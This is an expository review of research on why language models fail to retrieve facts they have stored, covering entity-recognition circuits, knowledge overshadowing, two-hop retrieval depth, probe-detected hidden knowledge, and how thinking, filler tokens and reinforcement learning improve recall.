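A model that fails to retrieve a fact could still decline to answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied what controls this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model. They traced how *features*, patterns of activity that researchers can match to a concept, influence one another. They found that the model declines by default when asked about people and other named things. Features that respond to familiar names, such as Michael Jordan, suppress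 this default and let the model answer.

IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* notes that the model sometimes suppresses its refusal to answer when it should not. For example, the name of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy may be familiar enough to suppress the refusal even though the model lacks the detail in question. In an interview with TWIML AI, Emmanuel Ameisen, one of the researchers, attributed such errors to separate circuits for recognition and recall. The model recognizes the name, recalls nothing specific, and still has to produce a word.

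Ferrando and colleagues found matching features in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, and confirmed by intervention that they affect its behaviour, according to *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post extends the work to other languages. In Arabic, the model confidently put the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and manipulating the recognition features still affected its answer. Recognition can apparently work the same way whether the stored fact is right or wrong.

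This mechanism fits the argument by Kalai and colleagues that training rewards guessing. It also predicts that invented answers should be most common for names that a model has seen often but knows little about, because a completely unknown name would leave the default in place. The mechanism explains why a model answers at all, but not why it would give a wrong answer when it has the right one stored.

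### The wrong attribute: overshadowing circuits

A vector that contains the right attribute also contains many others. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, GPT-2's top words included Thailand and Bangkok as well as Indonesia and Jakarta. The model can then extract the wrong attribute if the word that should determine the choice has too little influence.

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, looked for the circuits involved in knowledge overshadowing, which earlier work had described mainly as a statistical law. They trained Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights on statements of random tokens. Each statement had four tokens of shared wording, one distinguishing token and one answer. Common statements outnumbered rare ones by 5, 25 or 100 to 1.

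Early in training, the models often showed overshadowing on nearly every rare prompt, giving the common answer instead, but this error fell to zero with more passes through the data. Huang and colleagues attribute the drop to a shift in the source of the training error. At first most of it comes from the common statements, so training concentrates on those. Once the model has learned them, the rare statements make up a large share of the remaining error and have more influence on the updates.

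Larger models entered this stage earlier and left it sooner. That complicates Zhang and colleagues' claim that larger models overshadow more, because how two sizes compare can depend on when training stops. Models also recovered faster when the ratio of common to rare statements was higher. This does not mean that stronger competition helps, because the total amount of text was fixed, and a model at 100 to 1 had only about a seventeenth as many rare statements to memorise as one at 5 to 1.

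To find the circuit for a rare prompt, the researchers compared the network's activity on that prompt and on a common one that differed only in the distinguishing token. They estimated how much each connection affected the model's preference for the right answer over the common answer, then removed the connections with the least effect. In the remaining circuit, they looked for attention heads (the units that work in parallel within an attention block) that gave the distinguishing token more than 20% of their attention. Attention spread evenly over five tokens would give each one 20%.

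Such heads appeared as overshadowing receded and disappeared as it grew. In one network, a head in layer 5 attended strongly to the distinguishing token and passed information to the next feed-forward block, and at that layer the right answer overtook the common one. This suggests that the model favors the common answer over the rare fact partly because heads pass on too little information about the distinguishing token. But the evidence is mostly correlational, and the method selects connections that respond to the distinguishing token, so it tends to find heads that attend to that token.

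Huang and colleagues then tried a repair by removing connections from a fine-tuned model with 410 million weights until the remaining circuit best favoured the right answer. That circuit produced the right answer where the full network had not. They show this on one example and do not give a success rate. The search selects a circuit for favouring a particular answer, which a separate procedure must identify first. One success is therefore weak evidence of how often the method would work.

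### The right answer, too late

Some errors may occur because the network runs out of layers. Biran and colleagues tested prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". A model has to get from the song to John Lennon, then from Lennon to Yoko Ono, before it produces a word. They built 82,020 of these two-hop prompts from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and removed any that a model could answer by a shortcut, for example giving Yoko Ono in response to "The spouse of Imagine is".

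They then collected failures of use, in which the model got the whole prompt wrong but completed both halves correctly when given them separately.

The researchers read the vectors with a method called Patchscopes. They copied a vector from the two-hop prompt into a new prompt made up of names followed by short descriptions, such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East". The model then continued the pattern, and if it wrote about John Lennon, the copied vector probably represented him. In successful cases, Lennon usually became readable at the end of "Imagine" in the lower layers, and Yoko Ono became readable at the end of the whole prompt in the middle and upper layers.

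Given that order, the proposed explanation for the errors is that the network identifies Lennon too late, when the remaining layers may not hold the information about his wife. The table shows the average layer at which the intermediate name first became readable. The last two columns are percentages of the errors.

| Model | Layers | Intermediate name readable, correct cases | Intermediate name readable, errors | Right final answer readable (%) | Repaired by the best patch at the last position (%) |
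|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 47 | 42 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 33 | 36 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 40 | 47 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 50 | 58 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 65 | 56 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 52 | 62 |

The timing evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In four of the six models, the intermediate name appeared later in errors than in correct answers, though in Llama 2 7B the delay was only 0.2 layers. In the other two models, it appeared slightly earlier. Biran and colleagues also report that information tended to leave the first name sooner in errors, before the model had finished identifying the person. But they used a looser test for errors, counting any change in the text when they blocked a connection, whereas for correct answers the block had to make the answer wrong.

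A better test is to pass the information through some of the layers a second time. The researchers did this with *back-patching*, which works like the self-patching of Dai and colleagues but copies vectors only from later layers into earlier ones. At least one such patch produced the right answer for between 32% and 66% of the errors, depending on the model and the position patched.

As with self-patching, those figures are upper limits, because the researchers tried every pair of layers and counted a success if any pair worked. Answers that were already correct stayed correct in 100% of cases, which means little because one harmless patch was enough. But a good part of the gain remained when Dai and colleagues chose the pairs in advance. Together, the studies make a reasonable case that the depth at which a fact becomes available limits what a model can do with it.

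Adding layers does not automatically help. Mor Geva, who worked on both the lookup and the two-hop study, told Communications of the ACM that larger models still tend to use about the first half of their layers to extract one fact, because nothing pushes them to use fewer. The table partly fits this. Llama 3 70B has two and a half times as many layers as Llama 3 8B, but in correct cases it took three times as many layers to reach the intermediate name.

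The researchers could read the right final answer in a third to two-thirds of the errors. The models might have found the answer and then failed to output it, or the answer might have formed only after the researchers copied the vector. The new prompt gives the copied vector more layers to pass through, and these could turn a vector that represents only "Lennon's wife" into one that represents "Yoko Ono".

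The same readout might help settle whether models fail the car-wash question because the need for the car is inactive or because the short distance outweighs it. None of these studies tried this. If the readout found the need for the car in vectors taken from the description of the errand, in runs that ended in "walk", then the need was probably active but outweighed. Not finding it would be weaker evidence, since the method missed the intermediate name 25–54% of the time even in correct two-hop cases.

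### Answers that a model can recognise but does not generate

Patchscopes looks for an answer that the network has already begun to form. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked instead whether the network can tell right answers from wrong ones once it reads them. They define knowledge of a question $q$ as the share of pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, in which the correct one gets the higher score:

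$$K_q=\frac{1}{|A|\,|B|}\sum_{a\in A}\sum_{b\in B}\mathbf{1}\bigl[S(q,a)>S(q,b)\bigr].$$

$A$ is the set of correct answers, including rewordings, $B$ is the set of plausible wrong answers, and $S$ is the scoring method. A value of 1 means every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one, and random scoring would give 0.5 on average.

The definition lets us compare two kinds of score. *External* scores use only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of generating the answer or of judging it correct when asked. The *internal* score comes from a probe that reads the vectors the model computes while processing the question and a proposed answer. Gekhman and colleagues say the model has *hidden knowledge* when the internal score ranks answers better than every external score.

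The researchers tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question from each model, and another model marked them. If the reference answer was not among the samples, they added it. The probe ranked answers better than the best external score for every model and type of question, with an average relative gain of 40%. The gain was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama.

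The scores can differ, as they did when Gemma was asked which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.012, and in 1,000 attempts it never generated the reference answer, "Volvo Buses". Ranking the answers by how likely Gemma was to generate them put three of the eight pairs in the right order, so $K_q=0.375$. The probe ranked both Volvo answers above all four wrong ones, so $K_q=1$. But it gave "Volvo Buses" a score of only 0.465, and if used as a yes-or-no test with a threshold of one half, it would have rejected every answer on the list.

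For 9% of all questions, the probe scored the reference answer above every wrong answer, even though the model never generated it in 1,000 attempts. An answer with a probability of 0.3% would have appeared at least once about 95% of the time, so these answers must have been very unlikely. Some models had generated a correct answer in other words, as with "Volvo". The share was 7.2% when the researchers counted only questions where the model never generated a correct answer in any wording and the reference answer had a probability below 1%.

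Chance explains little of this for questions with long lists. Based on the paper's counts, each question about a spouse has roughly 200 different wrong answers, so a random score would rank the right answer first about once in 200 times. A random score would do so much more often on a short list like Volvo's, which has four wrong answers.

These results also show a limit of repeated sampling. Greedy decoding answered 21.2% of questions correctly on average. Using the probe to choose from 1,000 samples raised accuracy to 23.7%. Adding the reference answer whenever it was missing from the samples would have raised it to 32.0%.

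The usual objection to probes is that the classifier may learn the task itself instead of detecting knowledge stored in the model. To guard against this, Gekhman and colleagues used a simple linear probe, trained it on 2,000 separate questions and removed overlaps with the test questions so that it could not memorise the test answers. They chose training questions that the model had answered correctly, and gave the probe one right and one wrong answer from the same model for each. Recognising questions that were easy for the model would not have helped the probe, so the training favoured comparing answers.

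A probe could still learn general rules, such as scoring a manufacturer higher when its name overlaps with the product's. This rule would pick out "Volvo Buses" as the maker of the Volvo B58 without any knowledge of the B58. The researchers removed questions that contained the whole reference answer, which makes this rule less useful, but others are possible. A strong check would be to train the same probe on vectors from a model whose training data did not include the test facts. The remaining accuracy would measure how well the probe can do with general rules alone.

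Communications of the ACM describes a different control, from work by Charles Jin at MIT on a model trained on programs for a simple robot. Jin changed the meanings of the robot's commands, and the probe did not adapt to the new meanings. This suggests that the original probe had been reading the robot's position and direction from the model. The control is harder to apply to facts about spouses and authors, because they have no rules like the commands' meanings to change.

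Even a perfect probe would show only that the network can recognize the right answer, as multiple choice does, because the network has just read the proposed answer and can start a lookup from it. Hidden knowledge therefore shows that the weights hold evidence for the right answer, but the model may be unable to retrieve that answer from the question alone. The researchers tested no models larger than 9 billion weights, and the gap differed between Gemma and Llama, so the results give little basis for predicting the gap in current frontier models.

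### One fact or skill stored in several places

The reversal experiments suggested that a model may store a fact as two separate entries. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) propose that this kind of duplication is widespread. Their *fractured entangled representation* hypothesis is that ordinary training tends to split one concept into disconnected pieces that work in different contexts, and to tangle those pieces with unrelated ones, so that changing one disturbs others. If language models are organised this way, they could apply a principle correctly in one question and fail to apply it in another.

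The main evidence comes from tiny networks that each draw one image. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so researchers can display the activity of every unit as a picture. Kumar and colleagues started with a network that draws a skull, taken from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. They trained a second network to reproduce the skull by gradient descent, the standard training method.

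The two images look identical, but the networks produce them differently. The Picbreeder network builds a symmetrical pattern early and reuses it for both sides of the face. Changing some of its individual weights alters the image in an orderly way, such as by changing the height of the mouth. In the trained copy, symmetry appears only in the final layer, and changing a weight distorts the image. The researchers found the same contrast for two other images.

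This proves that identical outputs can hide very different internal organisation, but it is much weaker evidence about language models. The copy only had to match a single image, so its training did not reward features that could be reused in other images. The same concepts recur in many contexts in a language model's training data, which may encourage the model to share representations across them. Kumar and colleagues raise this possibility, and ask whether a network trained on trillions of skulls would learn a single representation of symmetry.

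For language models, Kumar and colleagues mostly offer examples of inconsistent behaviour. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three attempts, but got the same sum wrong three times when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace the first, third, fifth and seventh numbers in a list but not the corresponding words in a sentence. Kumar and colleagues call the GPT-3 result clear evidence of fracture, but six answers are too few to show that. GPT-3 could also have had a single procedure for adding that failed because the animals brought up a competing association. In the word task, GPT-4o changed "I am" to "You are", which broke the instruction but kept the sentence grammatical. It may have had one procedure for replacing items and a stronger habit of writing grammatical sentences.

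Measurements inside a language model give evidence both for and against the hypothesis. Kumar and colleagues cite the finding that Claude adds 36 and 59 partly by roughly estimating the size of the answer, which looks more like a collection of shortcuts than a general method. But *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the source of that finding, also reports that the model reuses the same addition circuitry in very different contexts. Under the hypothesis, such reuse should be missing. For now, the hypothesis is a conjecture about language models. A direct test would be to find the circuit a model uses for a principle in one context, disable it, and check whether the model can still apply that principle in another.

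## What thinking before answering recovers

The probe in the hidden-knowledge study picked out some right answers that the models had not generated in 1,000 attempts. A simpler way to look for unused knowledge is to let a model think before it answers. Thinking lets a model work through the steps of a maths problem, but a question like where Oasis played their first gig needs no steps if the model has stored the link between the band and the club. If thinking corrects a wrong answer to a question like this, the model had probably stored the fact but failed to recall it, though it might instead have guessed the answer or inferred it from other facts.

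### The same model with thinking on and off

*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in which thinking can be switched on or off: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. The weights are the same in both modes, so thinking cannot add stored facts. The test used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions. The EntityQuestions set covered the same four topics as the hidden-knowledge study, including spouses and record labels. The researchers chose these topics because each question has a clear answer that is hard to guess.

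They drew up to 100 answers per question and calculated pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is right. If $c$ of $n$ sampled answers are correct, the estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

If 2 of 100 sampled answers to a question are right, the question scores 0.02 at $k=1$ and about 0.75 at $k=50$. Large values of $k$ therefore show whether a model can produce a right answer, even if it rarely does.

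Thinking raised pass@k for every model on both sets of questions, and the gap between scores with and without thinking often widened as $k$ grew. In some cases, such as Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, the score nearly doubled. If thinking only made a model's likelier answers more frequent, the gap should have closed at high $k$. The widening is not conclusive, though, because a model that considers different candidates each time will also hit the right one more often by luck. Luck affects single-answer accuracy less, and that rose too. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it went from 20.6% to about 28% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 45.7% to about 57% on EntityQuestions.

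If thinking helped by breaking questions into steps, complex questions should benefit most. SimpleQA-Verified labels the questions that need reasoning or several steps, so the researchers compared these with the rest. They summarised each curve in one number, a weighted average of the relative gains:

$$\Omega=\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{100}k\,\dfrac{\text{pass@}k_{\text{on}}-\text{pass@}k_{\text{off}}}{\text{pass@}k_{\text{off}}}}{\sum_{k=1}^{100}k}.$$

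The upper half of the range of $k$ gets three-quarters of the weight. Gekhman and colleagues found no sign that complex questions gained more from thinking than simple ones, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro it was unclear whether complex questions gained at all. However, 903 of the 1,000 questions need only one step, so the complex group was small and its estimates were imprecise. The result shows that simple questions benefit from thinking, but it doesn't rule out a larger benefit for complex ones.

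The researchers also report that weaker models gained more, and suggest that these models hold more knowledge that they cannot reach directly. Part of this pattern arises because the measure divides each gain by the starting score. A ten-point rise counts as a 50% gain for a model that starts at 20%, but only 17% for one that starts at 60%.

### Filler text in place of thinking

To test whether the content of the thinking matters, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original text. With this filler, the model's single-answer accuracy rose from 0.206 without thinking to 0.262 on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 0.457 to 0.554 on EntityQuestions.

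The model might do better in thinking mode whatever the length of the filler, for example because more of its training took place in that mode. The researchers therefore ran a control in the same mode with the filler sentence appearing only once. The model consistently did better with the longer filler, which is good evidence that length itself helps. The rise from 0.206 to 0.262 still combines the effect of length with any effect of the mode.

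In one case, the researchers asked when the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. Without thinking, the model answered 2019. With ordinary thinking, it restated the question, planned a web search that it could not run, and gave the correct year, 2018. It also answered 2018 with the long filler, but not with the single sentence. One question about a year proves little, since neighbouring years are easy guesses, but it illustrates how thinking can help without containing any useful facts.

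Adding more filler improved performance on SimpleQA-Verified until the input reached about 2,000 tokens. Performance then declined steadily from about 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. No length of filler matched ordinary thinking across the range of $k$.

For single answers, however, filler did almost as well as ordinary thinking. With ordinary thinking, the model reached 28% on SimpleQA-Verified and 57% on EntityQuestions. Filler recovered roughly three-quarters of the gain on the first and more than four-fifths on the second, though these shares are approximate because the figures for ordinary thinking leave out a few questions. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that recalled facts drive most of the benefit of thinking, but they base this on results across many samples. For a user who sees only one answer, most of the improvement may come from the thinking mode and the extra computation.

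The researchers describe the extra tokens as a way around the limited depth of a single pass through the network. That explanation fits ordinary thinking better than it fits filler tokens. When a model writes its own text, it can put an intermediate result into words and read it back in at the first layer. Filler is fixed in advance, so it gives the network more positions to compute in parallel but no more layers in sequence. The filler result therefore doesn't directly support Biran and colleagues' idea that the network retrieves facts at too late a layer.

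Studies of other tasks show similar but less consistent benefits. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that filler helped several open models with tasks such as mental arithmetic, but only when it came between the question and the answer. This makes sense if the model uses the filler positions to process the question, because attention gives each position access only to the text up to that point. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) found that filler helped models with 1.7 to 32 billion weights, especially the smaller ones, without special training.

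The choice of filler can also greatly affect accuracy. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), Fibonacci numbers improved a Qwen3 model's multiplication by 1.5%, while lists of animals or fruits reduced its accuracy to nearly zero. The paper attributes some of these effects to a change in how the model responds, separate from any extra computation. "Let me think." is not quite neutral either, since people often write it before a careful answer, so repeating the recall experiment with dots would be a cleaner test.

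### Supplying only the related facts

Models rarely work through a chain of deductions when they think about a simple question. More often, Gemini 2.5 Flash listed candidate answers, recalled facts about the topic or described a search. Gekhman and colleagues propose that recalling related facts makes the right answer easier to retrieve. They call this *factual priming*, by analogy with spreading activation in human memory.

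To test this, the researchers had another model extract the facts from each thinking text and drop any that only restated the question. They then removed statements that gave away the answer, checking once for the correct answer and once for the answer the original model had given, because a model can also commit to a wrong answer. A fact could still mention the answer if it did not link it to the question.

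Gemini 2.5 Flash then answered again with only the remaining facts. In one condition, thinking was off and the facts were in the prompt. In another, thinking was on and the facts replaced the thinking text. Each condition had a control with meaningless text of about the same length.

The facts clearly helped more than the meaningless text, whether thinking was on or off. Even with thinking off, they recovered most of the improvement in pass@k. With thinking on, the short list of facts worked as well as the full thinking text on EntityQuestions and took much less computation.

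Some of the remaining facts may have helped the model guess, because seeing the right name, even in an unrelated statement, leaves it fewer names to choose from. The researchers repeated the thinking-off test after removing every fact that mentioned the answer. The benefit shrank but remained well above the control. This result is the most convincing part of the experiment because the model had to supply the answer itself.

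The control text contains no facts, so the experiment doesn't show how closely the facts have to relate to the question. Facts about a different person or place would be a useful comparison. The experiment also doesn't show that the facts work by priming. In one of the paper's examples, the model was asked for the tenth king of Nepal and answered "Jitari Malla" without thinking. With thinking, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. It also answered correctly with thinking off when it was given the list without the statement about the tenth king, but when given meaningless text instead, it named the seventh. Once nine kings are in the prompt, the question is close to asking who came next. The list may have primed the answer by making the prompt more like the text in which the model learned the name, or it may just have let the model count.

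### Luck, inference and elimination

Some of these gains could come from more varied answers rather than better recall. Calderon and colleagues therefore had the model attempt each question eight times, and measured both whether it was ever right and whether it was right nearly every time. More varied answers should raise the first measure but not the second.

In the Gemini and GPT-5 models trained to think, thinking increased both occasional and consistent successes. In three Gemma 3 models that were only prompted to reason, it produced more occasional successes but fewer consistent ones. GPT-4.1, also only prompted, improved slightly on both. Greater variety among answers therefore explains Gemma's gains well, but it is a poor explanation for those of the models trained to think. Training may account for the difference, although the researchers acknowledge that the models also differ in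 size and in many other ways.

Consistency doesn't rule out inference, because a model that infers an answer from other facts may do so every time. One of the arguments Calderon and colleagues make against inference is that thinking recovered far more encoded facts than unencoded ones. But they concede that a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it. The filler result is better evidence on this point because filler gives the model no written premises to reason from, though the network might still combine facts internally.

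Eliminating candidates is a different kind of alternative because it still depends on stored knowledge. A model that cannot recall Oasis when asked about the Boardwalk could list Manchester bands and check each one using the forward link from band to venue, as it can with multiple-choice options. Thinking would then work around the missing reverse link without repairing it. This may be why thinking helped GPT-5 more on WikiProfile's reverse questions than on its direct ones.

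*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) includes a model's thinking text that looks like such a search. Asked which country has the Manuel M. Torres Dam as its largest hydroelectric plant, the model considered Mexico, Venezuela, Vietnam and Colombia. It then gave the dam's fuller name, Manuel Moreno Torres, placed it on the Grijalva River in Chiapas, and answered Mexico. If the text reflects how the model reached its answer, the added details suggest that it recalled facts about the dam as well as eliminating countries.

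### When the recalled facts are wrong

The hints a model generates for itself can be false. To estimate the harm this does, Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash check each extracted fact with web search. They called a thinking text clean if all its facts were correct and hallucinated if at least one was wrong, and excluded texts that had no facts or could not be verified.

On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of clean texts led to the right answer, compared with 26.4% of hallucinated ones. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. But these comparisons combine all the questions, and a question about an obscure person is likely to produce both more false facts and more wrong answers.

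The researchers therefore compared clean and hallucinated texts for the same question, using questions with at least ten of each. They plotted accuracy after clean texts against accuracy after hallucinated ones and fitted a line. The slopes were 0.84 and 0.86, where a slope of 1 would suggest no difference.

Random error can also produce a slope below 1. Suppose false facts had no effect, the true success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and each clean rate came from ten texts. An ordinary fitted line would still have a slope of about 0.83, because noise in the horizontal values flattens it. With 50 texts per question, the slope would be about 0.96. The average difference between the two rates would be easier to interpret than the slope.

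Another of the paper's results gives a rough idea of how much accuracy differs between clean and hallucinated thinking texts for the same question. When the researchers simulated choosing only texts that contained facts for each question, accuracy was 30.2% on SimpleQA-Verified and 58.4% on EntityQuestions. Requiring all the facts to be correct raised accuracy by just over one point on each, to 31.3% and 59.8%. If half of the texts with facts contained an error, that difference would average only two to three points. Most of the 39-point gap on EntityQuestions would then come from differences between questions.

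The checking method may make the effect look larger than it is. The search model had to mark a fact as incorrect if it found no supporting evidence, so some obscure but true facts may have counted as false. The researchers checked only 20 verdicts by hand. All 20 were right, but that could plausibly happen by chance even if one verdict in ten were wrong.

Gekhman and colleagues write that hallucinated facts increase the likelihood of a wrong answer, but their design shows only an association. Comparing texts for the same question controls for the question's difficulty, but not for differences between runs. If a model confuses two people early in a run, that confusion may cause both the invented fact and the wrong answer. A causal test would insert a false fact into an otherwise unchanged text and let the model continue. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*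 (2026) uses this design for mathematics, with false statements worded as if the model had just remembered them. The same method would work for questions about people and places.

Longer thinking can also increase errors by making a model more likely to answer questions it would otherwise decline. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, varied how long 14 models thought about factual questions and told most of them to admit when they were unsure. Longer thinking did not consistently improve accuracy. On SimpleQA, GPT-OSS-20B's share of wrong answers rose by 25 percentage points at higher effort, and 95% of the new errors were on questions it had declined at lower effort. Grok-3 mini made fewer errors with more thinking, but mainly because it declined more often.

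This is consistent with the benefit of switching thinking on, because Zhao and colleagues compared shorter thinking with longer thinking, and they note that some thinking can still beat none. Their results fit the plateau in the filler experiment. They also argue mathematically that computation alone cannot give a model information it lacks. That limits what thinking can achieve, but it doesn't show how much stored information a model fails to use when it answers immediately.

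They also suspect confirmation bias, in which a model invents details to support an early guess. In GPT-OSS-20B's errors on SimpleQA, the wrong answer first appeared 46% of the way through the thinking at low effort and 17% of the way through at high effort. But the high-effort thinking was more than eight times as long on average, so the wrong answer probably appeared after more tokens than at low effort. The invented details in their examples are better evidence for the bias than these percentages.

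### Training models to recall

If models fail to reach facts they have stored, training might improve their access without teaching them new facts. Ma and Hewitt trained GPT-OSS-20B by reinforcement learning on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions. The model thought about each question and answered it eight times. An exact answer earned 1 point, a longer answer that contained the right one earned 0.5, and badly formatted replies lost 0.1. The training then compared each attempt's reward $r_k$ with the average of the group:

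$$A_k=r_k-\frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8}r_j.$$

It made attempts with a positive $A_k$ more likely and those with a negative $A_k$ less likely. The reward did not depend on whether the thinking was accurate.

The table shows percent accuracy before and after training. The looser score accepts extra words around the right answer. In the last column, the trained model's prompt also includes "think step-by-step".

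| Test | Exact match, before | Exact match, after | Looser score, before | Looser score, after | Looser score, after, with the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 36.5 | 63.6 | 60.1 | 70.0 | 70.6 |
| Natural Questions | 6.0 | 18.2 | 30.7 | 34.9 | 36.5 |
| HotpotQA | 7.5 | 17.0 | 25.5 | 27.6 | 28.2 |
| SimpleQA | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| StrategyQA | 71.5 | 74.5 | – | – | – |

Much of the rise in exact matches reflects shorter, better-formatted answers, so the looser score is a better measure of recall. That score rose by 9.9 points on TriviaQA but by at most 4.2 on the tests the model had not trained for. The 0.6-point rise on SimpleQA could be due to chance. Fine-tuning the model on its own successful thinking texts gave smaller gains, reaching 63.8% on TriviaQA.

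Ma and Hewitt call the phrase "think step-by-step" a "cue", but it doesn't suggest any particular answer. Before training, it raised GPT-OSS-20B's looser score by 1.1 points on TriviaQA and 1.3 on Natural Questions. Thinking itself mattered much more, since the score on TriviaQA was only 45.2% without it. After training, the phrase still improved the looser score slightly but reduced exact matches by 1.5 to 3.1 points on the first three tests in the table. The model apparently hadn't learned to use thinking as well as it could, though the remaining gain is small.

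The trained model's thinking was slightly longer but not obviously better. Often it reached the right answer sooner. Asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model considered Rabindranath Tagore and settled on "Abdul Hamid", while the trained model immediately wrote Rudyard Kipling. The training may have improved the model's direct recall more than its thinking.

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested direct recall by training models to answer without thinking. They used Qwen, Llama and OLMo models with 7 or 8 billion weights, and removed test questions about facts that also appeared in the training questions. Ma and Hewitt report no such filter. Accuracy rose by an average of about 27% in relative terms. Llama 3.1 8B went from 30.2% to 46.4% on Natural Questions, and a Qwen model with 72 billion weights went from 34.6% to 49.6%. Training did not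 help noticeably on SimpleQA, where the models rarely produced a right answer to reward. Prompting the original models to reason step by step helped less than training, and taking the most common of 32 answers helped very little.

Sampling showed that the models could already produce many of the recovered answers before training. They often needed 16 or 32 attempts to match what the trained models achieved in one or two, but the difference narrowed considerably by 256 attempts. Training also corrected 6–13% of the errors for which the right answer had not appeared in 128 earlier samples. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had stored some of those facts, although some corrections may be lucky guesses.

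The test facts were not in the training questions, so reinforcement learning cannot have strengthened them one by one. It must have changed something more general, which may include the form of the answers. Out of 100 answers from before training and 100 from after, the automatic grader accepted 45 and 59, a rise of 14. Human judges accepted 56 and 64, a rise of only 8. These small samples suggest that the trained models also learned to give answers that the grader could recognise more easily.

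*Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) supports the idea that some of what reinforcement learning adds is better access to stored knowledge. On a test of medical concepts, DeepSeek-R1, which was trained by reinforcement learning, scored 24 points higher than DeepSeek-V3. When a prompt guided the models through the hierarchy of concepts step by step, the gap fell to 7 points. The prompt didn't change the weights, so DeepSeek-V3 had probably already stored much of the knowledge it seemed to lack.
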